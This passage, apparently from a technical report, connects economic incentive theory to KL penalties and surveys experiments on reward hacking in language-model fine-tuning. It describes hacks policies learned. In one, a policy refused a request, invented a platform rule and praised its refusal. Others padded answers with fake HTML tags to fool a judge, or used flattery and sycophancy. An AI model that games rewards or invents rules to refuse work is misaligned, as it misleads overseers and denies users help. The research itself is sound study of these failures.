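where θ is the angle between *f* and *g*. This is Baker's condition. The first factor, |*f*|/|*g*|, corrects for scale, since a measure that rises a lot for little real value deserves a small bonus per unit. The second is alignment. With the lengths of *f* and *g* fixed, the best incentive is strongest when they point the same way and falls to zero when they are at right angles. Even the best bonus rate recovers only a fraction cos²θ of the possible surplus, which is half at 45 degrees and a quarter at 60. A firm can compare that loss with the price of a better measure.

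The table below applies the formula to a perfect measure and to three imperfect ones that Gibbons mentions.

| What the employer values | What the measure records | Best bonus rate | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ + *a*₂ | *a*₁ + *a*₂ | 1 | 100% |
| *a*₁ + *a*₂ | *a*₁ | 1 | 50% |
| *a*₁ | *a*₁ + *a*₂ | 1/2 | 50% |
| *a*₁ | *a*₂ | 0 | 0% |

The second row may be surprising. A measure that misses half the job wastes half the possible surplus, but the best bonus rate is the same as for a perfect measure. The worker neglects *a*₂ with or without the bonus, and the assumed cost function lets the worker do more of *a*₁ without doing less of *a*₂. (Gibbons points out that this cost function rules out competition for attention, which is what did the damage in the builder's case.)

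In the third row, the bonus pays for something useless, and the employer should halve it. Sears had this problem when it paid its auto-repair mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized. Mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992. Similarly, a designer should weaken the incentives when a proxy reward rewards a hack, whereas a proxy that omits something useful wastes an opportunity.

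### The same formula for a KL penalty

Baker's condition has a counterpart in fine-tuning. The derivation below is original, not taken from a published paper, and it relies on strong simplifying assumptions:

- A list of numerical features *x*, such as thoroughness and politeness, describes each response.
- Under the reference model, the features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², written N(0, σ²I).
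- The proxy reward is *g*·*x*, and the true value of a response is *f*·*x* − ½κ|*x*|².
- Training reaches the optimal policy for the reverse KL penalty.

The constant κ measures the designer's real loss from drift. For instance, responses far outside the reference model's usual range may be hard to read.

As with normally distributed scores, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's variance and shifts only the mean, here to (σ²/β)*g*. Write *u* for σ²/β, which plays the part of incentive strength. Compared with the reference model, the policy's average true value changes by

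$$u\,(f\cdot g)-\tfrac12\,\kappa\,u^2|g|^2,\qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad u^*=\frac{f\cdot g}{\kappa\,|g|^2}$$

That is Baker's formula with κ in the place of the worker's effort cost, which the model above fixed at a coefficient of 1.

Suppose the designer values two features equally, *f* = (1, 1), but the proxy reward records only the first, *g* = (1, 0), with κ = 0.5 and σ² = 1.

| KL weight β | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true value |
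|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 32 | 8 | −8 |

The proxy reward doubles each time β is halved, while the true value peaks at β = 0.5 and then falls sharply as β shrinks further. Experiments with real reward models have produced curves with a similar rise and fall. A policy with the same variance and its mean at (2, 2) would gain 2, but training on this proxy can't reach that policy because it never moves the second feature.

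As in the second row of the bonus table, the omission doesn't change the best strength. If the proxy recorded both features, the best β would still be 0.5, but the gain would be the full 2. A hack does change the best strength. If the designer values only the first feature while the proxy rewards both, so that *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1), the best β is 1 and the gain is only 0.5. If the designer can block the hack altogether, the best β falls to 0.5 and the gain rises to 1, so banning a hack makes stronger incentives worthwhile. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, bans go with weak incentives, but there the banned activities earn the employee nothing under the performance measure.

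The example also gives β a natural yardstick. The policy's KL divergence is *u*²|*g*|²/2σ², and its loss from drift is ½κ*u*²|*g*|², so each nat of divergence does κσ² of real harm. Rearranging the formula for *u*\* gives the best KL weight:

$$\beta^*=\kappa\sigma^2\cdot\frac{|g|^2}{f\cdot g}$$

If the proxy reward captures *f* exactly, the last factor is 1 and the designer should set the penalty equal to the harm from drift, much as economists recommend taxing pollution at the value of the damage. If the proxy overstates *f* or rewards useless features, the factor exceeds 1 and the penalty should exceed the harm.

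If κ is zero and *f*·*g* is positive, the true value rises in proportion to *u* without limit, so β should go to zero however badly aligned the proxy is. In this example, a poor proxy doesn't justify weak incentives unless the policy also does real harm as it drifts.

The main difference between the KL penalty and effort cost is that effort is a real loss to somebody, while the penalty is only a term in the objective. The employer had to compensate the salesperson for effort, but nobody is worse off by β·KL when training ends. The penalty therefore doesn't appear in the true value, and raising it protects nothing unless drift is harmful in some other way.

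*Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models a manager with private information who divides a fixed resource between two uses. The firm loses ½*k* times the squared deviation from its baseline allocation, and the manager bears a personal cost of ½*c* times the squared deviation from the allocation the manager prefers. If the performance measures are perfect and the firm's baseline matches the manager's preferred allocation, the best bonus rate on each use is *c*/(*c* + *k*). Even with perfect measures, then, the best incentive is only half strength when *c* and *k* are equal, and it reaches full strength when *k* is zero.

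The manager moves the allocation by the bonus rate divided by *c*, so the best contract produces a response of 1/(*c* + *k*) per unit of difference in payoffs. The manager's cost *c* appears in the sum because the firm has to compensate the manager for it. The corresponding figure for a policy with a perfect proxy is 1/κ, which does not depend on the designer's β.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet's main result is that when one dimension is poorly measured, a firm does best to hire a manager who personally favours that dimension, because it can then offer strong incentives on the other without the manager neglecting the first. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for companies that pursue both profit and social impact. A designer could try something similar by choosing a different reference model. In the two-feature example with β = 0.5, a reference model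 whose mean response was (0, 2) would lead to a policy with a mean of (2, 2), the best possible.

### When one improvement costs another

So far the features have moved independently, which rules out the builder's problem. In a real reference model, features are correlated. For example, longer answers may tend to be more thorough and less clear. Rewarding one feature therefore also moves the features correlated with it. If the features have unit variance, each unit the policy gains on the rewarded feature changes another feature by the correlation between the two.

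The correlation plays the role that shared effort costs play in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. To raise thoroughness without losing clarity, the policy would have to favour combinations that the reference model rarely produces, which would incur a large KL penalty. The next table uses the earlier example, in which two features are equally valuable but only the first is rewarded, with κ = 0.5.

| Correlation under the reference model | Best β | Gain in true value |
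|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| −1 | None: don't train | 0 |

When the rewarded feature and the other feature have a correlation of −1, each unit gained on the first means a unit lost on the second, and drift does further harm. The designer should therefore keep the reference model unchanged, which corresponds to the fixed wage. At a correlation of −0.5, training is still worthwhile, but the KL weight should be two and a half times as high as for independent features.

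An intermediate β is best only if drift does harm. If it does none (κ = 0), β should go to zero when the rewarded feature brings enough of the other feature with it, and the designer shouldn't use the reward at all when the rewarded feature displaces too much of the other.

### A covariance test for any reward

The normal distribution made the arithmetic easy, but part of the result is general. Let *V* be the true value of a response and *r* its proxy reward, and let both be bounded. Differentiating the formula for the optimal policy with respect to 1/β gives

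$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(V,r)$$

The derivation takes two steps. The logarithm of the optimal policy is ln π₀ + *r*/β − ln *Z*, so its derivative with respect to 1/β is the reward minus the average reward. Weighting *V* by that difference and averaging gives the covariance. At very large β the policy is almost the same as the reference model, which gives the first-order approximation

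$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(V,r)}{\beta}$$

A little training therefore helps if, among the reference model's own responses, those with higher scores tend to be better. In the two-feature example with no correlation, the covariance is 1. (The features there are unbounded, but the formula still applies.) The approximation predicts a gain of 0.1 at β = 10, where the actual gain is 0.0975. At β = 0.5 it predicts a gain of 2, twice the actual gain.

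Lowering β improves the true value while the covariance between reward and true value across the current policy's responses is positive, and reduces it once the covariance turns negative. In the two-feature example, the covariance is 0.5 at β = 1, zero at β = 0.5 and −1 at β = 0.25, so the place to stop is β = 0.5. A developer who can't write down the true objective can still ask people to judge a sample of the policy's responses, and check whether the higher-scoring ones are still better.

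The comparison has to be between responses to the same prompt. Gibbons relays a similar warning from Baker about firms, that a good performance measure must induce valuable actions, not just correlate with value. Accounting earnings and the share price can correlate closely because both follow the business cycle, yet paying managers on earnings encourages them to neglect the long run.

In training, differences in prompt difficulty can also make a bad reward look accurate. Suppose two answers to an easy question have true quality 10 and 9 and receive scores of 8 and 9, while two answers to a hard question have quality 2 and 1 and receive scores of 0 and 1. Quality and score have a correlation of 0.97 across the four answers, but on each question the worse answer gets the higher score. Training can only shift probability between answers to the same question, so this reward would make the model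 worse.

A covariance measured on the reference model can also fail to reveal a rare hack. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are wrong, with a score and true value of 0, and half are right, with a score of 0.5 and a true value of 1, except for a one-in-a-million hack with a score of 1 and a true value of −1. The covariance is clearly positive, at 0.125, and the hack changes it by only about one part in 100,000. As β falls, the average true value rises from 0.50 to 0.99 at β = 0.1, then drops to 0.92 at 0.05, 0.30 at 0.04 and −0.94 at 0.03.

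In this example, drift is harmful only because strong incentives move the policy toward responses that the proxy reward badly overrates. Being unusual doesn't itself lower a response's value. The harm is still real, and it justifies a KL weight well above zero. How soon it begins depends on how common very large scoring errors are.

### A fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang draw a broader conclusion from the multitask model. They argue that reward hacking is inevitable for any optimized AI agent, whatever the training method. Their main proposition uses four axioms, chosen so that no alignment researcher should want to deny them:

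1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent divides a finite stock of resources among the dimensions.

They also assume that the agent behaves as if it maximized a weighted sum of the quality dimensions, with diminishing returns to effort on each. The weight on an evaluated dimension is a mixture of the reward and the designer's valuation, while an unevaluated dimension gets only a scaled-down version of the designer's valuation. The proposition is that every unevaluated dimension receives at most the ideal effort, and typically less, and that the designer is worse off than under the ideal allocation.

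The proof is by contradiction. Relative to the designer's valuations, the agent's weights are lowest on the unevaluated dimensions. If the agent put more than the ideal effort into one of these, balancing its marginal returns would require it to exceed the ideal on every dimension with a higher relative weight too, and its total effort would exceed the budget.

That last step relies entirely on axiom 4. Wang and Huang justify the axiom by noting that all inference uses finite computation. This is true, but their proof also needs the dimensions to compete for a budget that binds, which is doubtful for a model well below its token limit, and some qualities use no resources. Wang and Huang offer sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as an example of too much effort on user satisfaction and too little on accuracy, but agreeing with a user takes no more tokens than disagreeing. That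 conflict seems better described as a negative correlation between pleasing answers and accurate ones than as a shortage of effort.

Much depends on the budget, as a small example shows. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, each yields twice the square root of the effort spent on it, and the designer evaluates only the first.

| | Effort on the evaluated dimension | Effort on the unevaluated dimension |
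|---|---|---|
| Ideal allocation, budget of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's weights 1 and 0.5, budget of 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Same, with the reward tripled | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| Agent's weights 1 and 0.5, no budget, effort costs 1 per unit | 1 | 0.25 |
| Same, with the reward tripled | 4 | 0.25 |

The agent neglects the unevaluated dimension in both versions, but a stronger reward makes the neglect worse only under the budget. If effort is penalized instead of budgeted, tripling the reward adds effort to the evaluated dimension and takes none from the unevaluated one. The neglect is therefore fairly robust, but the argument against strong incentives depends on the budget.

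One of Wang and Huang's corollaries is wrong as stated. Assuming equal returns to effort across dimensions, they conclude that an evaluated dimension gets too little effort whenever the reward weights it below the designer's valuation. In the example with a budget of 2, lowering the reward weight from 1 to 0.8 brings it below the designer's valuation of 1. The agent's weights become 0.9 and 0.5, and it puts 1.53 units of effort into the evaluated dimension, when the ideal is 1. The agent spends its whole budget, so the effort it withholds from the unevaluated dimension goes into the evaluated one.

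A separate result adds a fifth axiom, that pairs of tools create new quality dimensions, such as whether the agent passed one tool's output correctly to another. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools give at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the evaluated share of dimensions shrinks towards zero as tools are added. This count gives every dimension equal weight, though. If a few interactions account for most of the value, an evaluation could cover a tiny share of the dimensions and still capture most of that value.

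Wang and Huang recommend wider evaluation and training that makes the agent internalize the designer's preferences. Their model also implies that weakening the reward would help, though they don't discuss this. As the reward weights shrink towards zero, the agent's remaining weights become proportional to the designer's, and its allocation approaches the ideal. This is like paying the builder a fixed wage. It works in their model because the agent already gives some weight to everything the designer values, in the right proportions, and spends its whole budget even when no reward depends on it.

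## Experiments on the KL penalty and reward hacking

Testing whether a KL penalty protects the true objective in practice requires a way to measure that objective. Paying people to judge enough responses at every stage of many training runs would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead of human judges.

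This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to compare pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons. The small models supplied the proxy reward, and the gold model's score served as the true objective. They optimized language models against these proxies with PPO and with best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged, draws *n* responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

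One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, "A sponge" scored highest on a small proxy, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 responses, the highest-scoring one described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the gold score for this one later recovered. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

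Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several KL penalty weights. At any given divergence from the reference model, the penalty increased the policy's proxy reward, as the theory predicts, but did not measurably improve its gold score. A higher KL weight made the policy settle closer to the reference model, and stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence gave about the same gold score.

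The penalty was therefore useful, because a policy held near the peak does better than one that trains far past it, but the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, so even their unpenalized runs drifted slowly.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, and they trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate it. When these judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy eventually hacked the reward severely. Using larger judges only delayed the hacking, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it.

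Liu and colleagues found reward hacking in the responses of policies trained with small judges that reasoned before scoring, even though the gold score had kept rising throughout training. One policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a platform rule that banned it, and add a note praising the refusal, and the gold judge gave these answers high scores. The gold score is itself a proxy, so experiments of this design can miss any hack that also earns a high gold score.

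### The shape of the hump

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(A-B\,d)\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; d\,(A-B\ln d)$$

*A* and *B* are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the gold score up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

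A quadratic loss from drift, as in the example with normally distributed features, predicts exactly the best-of-*n* formula, in which the gain is proportional to *d* and the loss to *d*². This match is this report's own calculation; Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by trying several on the data. However, the example describes a policy trained with a KL penalty, not best-of-*n*, and the curve for reinforcement learning has a different shape. The table rescales both curves so that they peak at the same place and height.

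| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Quadratic loss from drift | Fitted curve for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% of the peak gain | 85% |
| Same | 100% | 100% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 9 times | −300% | −30% |
| 16 times | −800% | −155% |

An intermediate incentive is best on both curves, but overshooting the peak does much less harm on the fitted curve. A designer who assumed a quadratic loss would worry too much about setting β slightly too low.

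The difference may have more to do with how KL divergence measures drift than with the harm from drift. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, and some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. The formula for reinforcement learning also can't be right very close to the reference model, where its slope is infinite. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

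*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) accounts for the rising side of the hump. It assumes that the true values of responses follow a normal distribution, and proves that a policy with a divergence of *K* nats from the reference model can't improve on it by more than √(2*K*) standard deviations. That limit is 2 standard deviations at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats.

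The amount of preference data also limits how far the policy can usefully diverge from the reference model. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* responses, and the best of 2*M* draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 ln 2*M*) standard deviations above the average. Beyond a divergence of roughly ln *M* nats, the data provides no further guidance. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the limit by only about 2.3 nats.

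Aouad and colleagues checked the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of *M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. They used best-of-*n* and directly reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy.

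The theory agrees with the economic argument for weak incentives, since a proxy based on less data should get a smaller divergence budget. But it doesn't explain why the gold score falls after the peak. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate given the data, so optimizing it further eventually stops raising the gold score but never lowers it. The gold score falls only if the reward model makes systematic errors on the responses it scores highest.

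### When no KL weight is high enough

Some errors in a proxy reward are too large for a KL penalty to control. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and study the case where the error has a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. The distribution of wealth, for example, has a heavy tail, unlike that of height.

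Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, so its true value need not rise at all.

A numerical example illustrates their construction. Suppose that under the reference model, the average score is 0 and responses scoring *t* or more have probability 1/*t*³ when *t* is large. A policy that gives such responses a fraction 10/*t* of the time, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises the average score by at least about 10 points. The last column shows the divergence if the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, a tail just light enough that the theorem does not apply.

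| Score of the hack | How often the policy uses it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 10 |

A hack that scores a hundred times as much needs to appear only a hundredth as often to raise the average reward by the same amount. It is also rarer under the reference model, but the KL penalty per appearance grows only with the logarithm of that rarity, so the total penalty is much smaller. With the exponential tail, rarity grows fast enough to cancel this reduction, and raising the average reward by 10 points always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

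The formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply in the heavy-tailed case, because *Z*, the total it divides by, is infinite at every β. Raising β therefore can't give the objective a maximum. Capping the divergence can't either, because the policies in the table fit under any cap.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, lowering β raises the true value without limit. In the odds formula, the exponential of true value plus error is a product of two exponentials, so the policy favours valuable responses as strongly as it would without the errors. It also wastes some divergence on favouring responses that the errors overrate.

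There is little evidence on how often real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with roughly 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses written by a chat model looked approximately normally distributed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting, since a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

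Strictly, a reward model that scores responses of limited length can't have a heavy tail, because there are finitely many responses and one has the highest score. The theorem matters in practice when scores keep growing faster than the logarithm of the responses' rarity over the range that training can reach. A right-or-wrong reward can't grow this way, but a trading agent's profit might. Clipping the profit would remove the tail but also make the agent indifferent between a large loss and a ruinous one.

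If most reward models have light tails, the hump that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true value. Suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, and the true value stops improving, even though the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality.

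### A steeper charge for rare responses

A policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response has a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a charge that rises much faster with rarity. It is proportional to the square root of the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which for single responses is

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]-1$$

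The same policy has a χ² divergence of 999,999, whose square root is about 1,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward has a positive correlation *c* with the true reward when the reference model is acting. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference model, they prove that

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1c\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

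The proxy reward equals *c* times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − *c*². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − *c*²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond this must come from the true reward.

Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, and the policy keeps only the highest-scoring responses. Keeping the top half guarantees a true gain of 0.25 standard deviations, and keeping the top third guarantees 0.30, but keeping only the top tenth does not guarantee any gain. These are worst cases; if the two rewards were jointly normal, keeping the top tenth would bring a true gain of 1.4 standard deviations.

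The penalty should be larger when the proxy is less closely correlated with the true objective. Per standard deviation of proxy reward, it should be 0.31 when the correlation is 0.95, 0.6 when it is 0.8 and 0.87 when it is 0.5. Economists likewise advise weakening incentives when performance is badly measured. The reason here is caution about what the proxy might be missing, so the advice applies even if drift isn't harmful in itself. To set the penalty, the designer needs to estimate the correlation by scoring some of the reference model's behaviour by the true objective.

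The χ² penalty also blocks the policies in the heavy-tail example. As the hack's score rises from 1,000 to 10 million, the square root of the χ² divergence grows from about 300 to about 30,000, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. More generally, a policy can't gain more proxy reward than the proxy's standard deviation multiplied by that square root, so the penalty limits the gain whenever the standard deviation is finite.

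Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of charge in five environments, each with a proxy that invites hacking:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commuting time. Unpenalized cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast.
- A pandemic simulator leaves the political cost of some decisions out of the proxy.
- A simulator of insulin treatment puts too much weight on the price of insulin.
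- A robot that waters tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered.
- A language model trains on a small reward model, and a larger one supplies the true reward.

In the first four, the policy takes many steps, so small changes in its actions can add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's choices of action, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalized changes in how often the policy reached each combination of state and action. For a chatbot that answers once, the two penalties are the same.

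The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each charge at its best weight. Higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No charge | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
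| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty did far better than none. Replacing KL with χ² made a large difference only in the tomato task, and in the insulin task, including states in the penalty mattered much more than switching to χ². In the language model task, χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that χ² worked over a wider range of weights. This may be its main practical benefit, since a designer who can't measure the true reward won't know the best weight.

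These results don't contradict the finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping. The unpenalized language model finished at 9.16, well below the 16.37 it started with, so a designer could have done better by not training it. It would be fairer to compare the penalized run with an unpenalized run stopped at its best point.

### Moving the reference model

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied a KL penalty whose reference model changes during training. Every 200 steps, they replaced the reference model with a copy of the current policy, so the penalty only measured drift since the last replacement. They trained the policy to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate gold model to judge how often the policy's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

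| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference model | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The size of these gains is surprising, because in theory a reset is just an indirect way of lowering β. The odds formula implies that *k* stages that each reach their optimum produce the same policy as a single stage with a KL weight of β/*k*. For example, five stages at β = 0.3 should produce the same policy as one long stage at β = 0.06.

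Ackermann and colleagues ran this comparison on Pythia 1B. After about 1,200 steps, the two runs had fairly similar proxy scores, as expected from the algebra, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score. No constant KL weight matched the resets. Keeping the original reference model and lowering β in stages, to β/2, β/3 and so on, helped somewhat, but less than the resets did.

Their explanation is that a reset keeps the policy in a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward, while a lower β gives it the same freedom without keeping it there. At the start of each stage, the reward climbs quickly and the gradient is large. After the reward levels off, further training keeps shrinking the gradient, and the policy settles in such a region. In the run they tracked, the reward model also became more accurate on the policy's own responses as this happened.

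This result complicates the comparison with effort cost. In a standard contract model, the reward and the cost alone determine behaviour, so two schemes with the same optimum are interchangeable. In these experiments, two such schemes led to different behaviour, because neither run necessarily reached its optimum and the training path affected which responses the policy learned. A designer who knows β and the reward exactly may therefore still not know how strong the incentive will be.

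### Penalizing steep rewards

If resets help by leading the policy to flat regions, a designer could aim for flat regions directly. Ackermann and colleagues did this with a method they call gradient regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The gradient measures how fast the expected proxy reward changes as the policy's weights change. The program computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to steer the policy away from steep regions.

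The argument is that hacks often get high scores that drop sharply when the response changes slightly. For example, an AI judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of odd formatting, but score nearly the same answer much lower without it. If the true value changes smoothly between similar responses, a proxy whose scores differ sharply between them must be wrong about at least one. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for policies with continuous, normally distributed actions. Language models choose among discrete tokens, so for them the argument depends mainly on the experiments.

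The next table compares the methods on Qwen2.5 models. The first three rows give win rates on general instructions, with a learned reward model as the proxy. The other rows give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where either a rule or a small language model checks the answers.

| Proxy reward and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
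| Learned reward model, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped most where the proxy was easiest to exploit. The judge was given the correct answer but still gave high scores to responses padded with brackets and invented HTML tags. Without a penalty, the 1.5B policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. A KL penalty prevented this collapse, and the gradient penalty raised accuracy by another 12 points.

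With the rule, which is much harder to exploit, the KL penalty did not help the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's score by 8 points. This is roughly what the theory of weak incentives predicts for an accurate measure. The rule could still be hacked somewhat because it also gave points for formatting, and policies trained without the penalty concentrated on those easier points.

The gradient penalty's lead over the KL penalty is less certain than the table suggests. Ackermann and colleagues tuned both methods for the learned reward models, but on the mathematics problems they carried over a single KL weight of 0.05 and tried a higher learning rate for the gradient penalty. They also put the KL estimate in the loss, although Shah and colleagues got better accuracy with an estimate in the reward. No policy had more than 3 billion parameters.

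The result for learned reward models seems fairly robust. Ackermann and colleagues reran the full 1.5B experiment with two more reward models, and the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Reference resets came out ahead only with the most accurate of the three reward models.

A gradient penalty resembles effort cost even less than a KL penalty does. The gradient is zero wherever the proxy reward reaches its maximum, so the penalty is zero there too. The policy that maximizes the proxy therefore stays optimal however heavy the penalty is, and the penalty only makes training less likely to end on a sharp peak. It doesn't protect against a broad, flat hack. For example, if a judge gives high scores to flattery in any form, small changes to a flattering response won't affect its score. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even cause hacking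 if the proxy has a flat but incorrect maximum, though they didn't observe this.

### Stopping early

Early stopping limits total optimization without adding a penalty to the reward. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did no more for the gold score than early stopping did. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a case where early stopping did better. A program monitored the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and stopped the run when it detected signs of reward hacking. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model beat one trained with a KL penalty on the same kind of reward model. The paper's explanation is that the penalty restricts which policies training can reach, including good ones.

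Ackermann and colleagues found contrary evidence in experiments with learned reward models. They stopped every run early, including the unpenalized ones, and the KL penalty still raised the win rate from 21.7% to 27.6% for the 1.5B policy and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the 3B policy. The penalty must have changed what the policies learned, as well as how far they moved from their starting point. The studies used different models, algorithms and forms of the penalty, so it is hard to say which difference matters, and Gao and colleagues' warning about training settings looks justified.

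Stopping early also ends everything else the policy is learning. On a harder set of math problems, Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy without a penalty and grouped the questions by how well the original model did on them. No single stopping point was best for both the easiest and the hardest groups. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest.

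Early stopping and a KL penalty require different knowledge. To stop at the right time, a designer needs some measure of the true objective during training, such as human ratings of sampled responses or a reliable hacking detector. A designer who uses a KL penalty can choose β beforehand and leave the run alone, but has to guess how far the policy can drift before the proxy becomes unreliable. β acts like a tax on drift, and early stopping acts like a quota. Both weaken the incentive to pursue the proxy without making the proxy more accurate.

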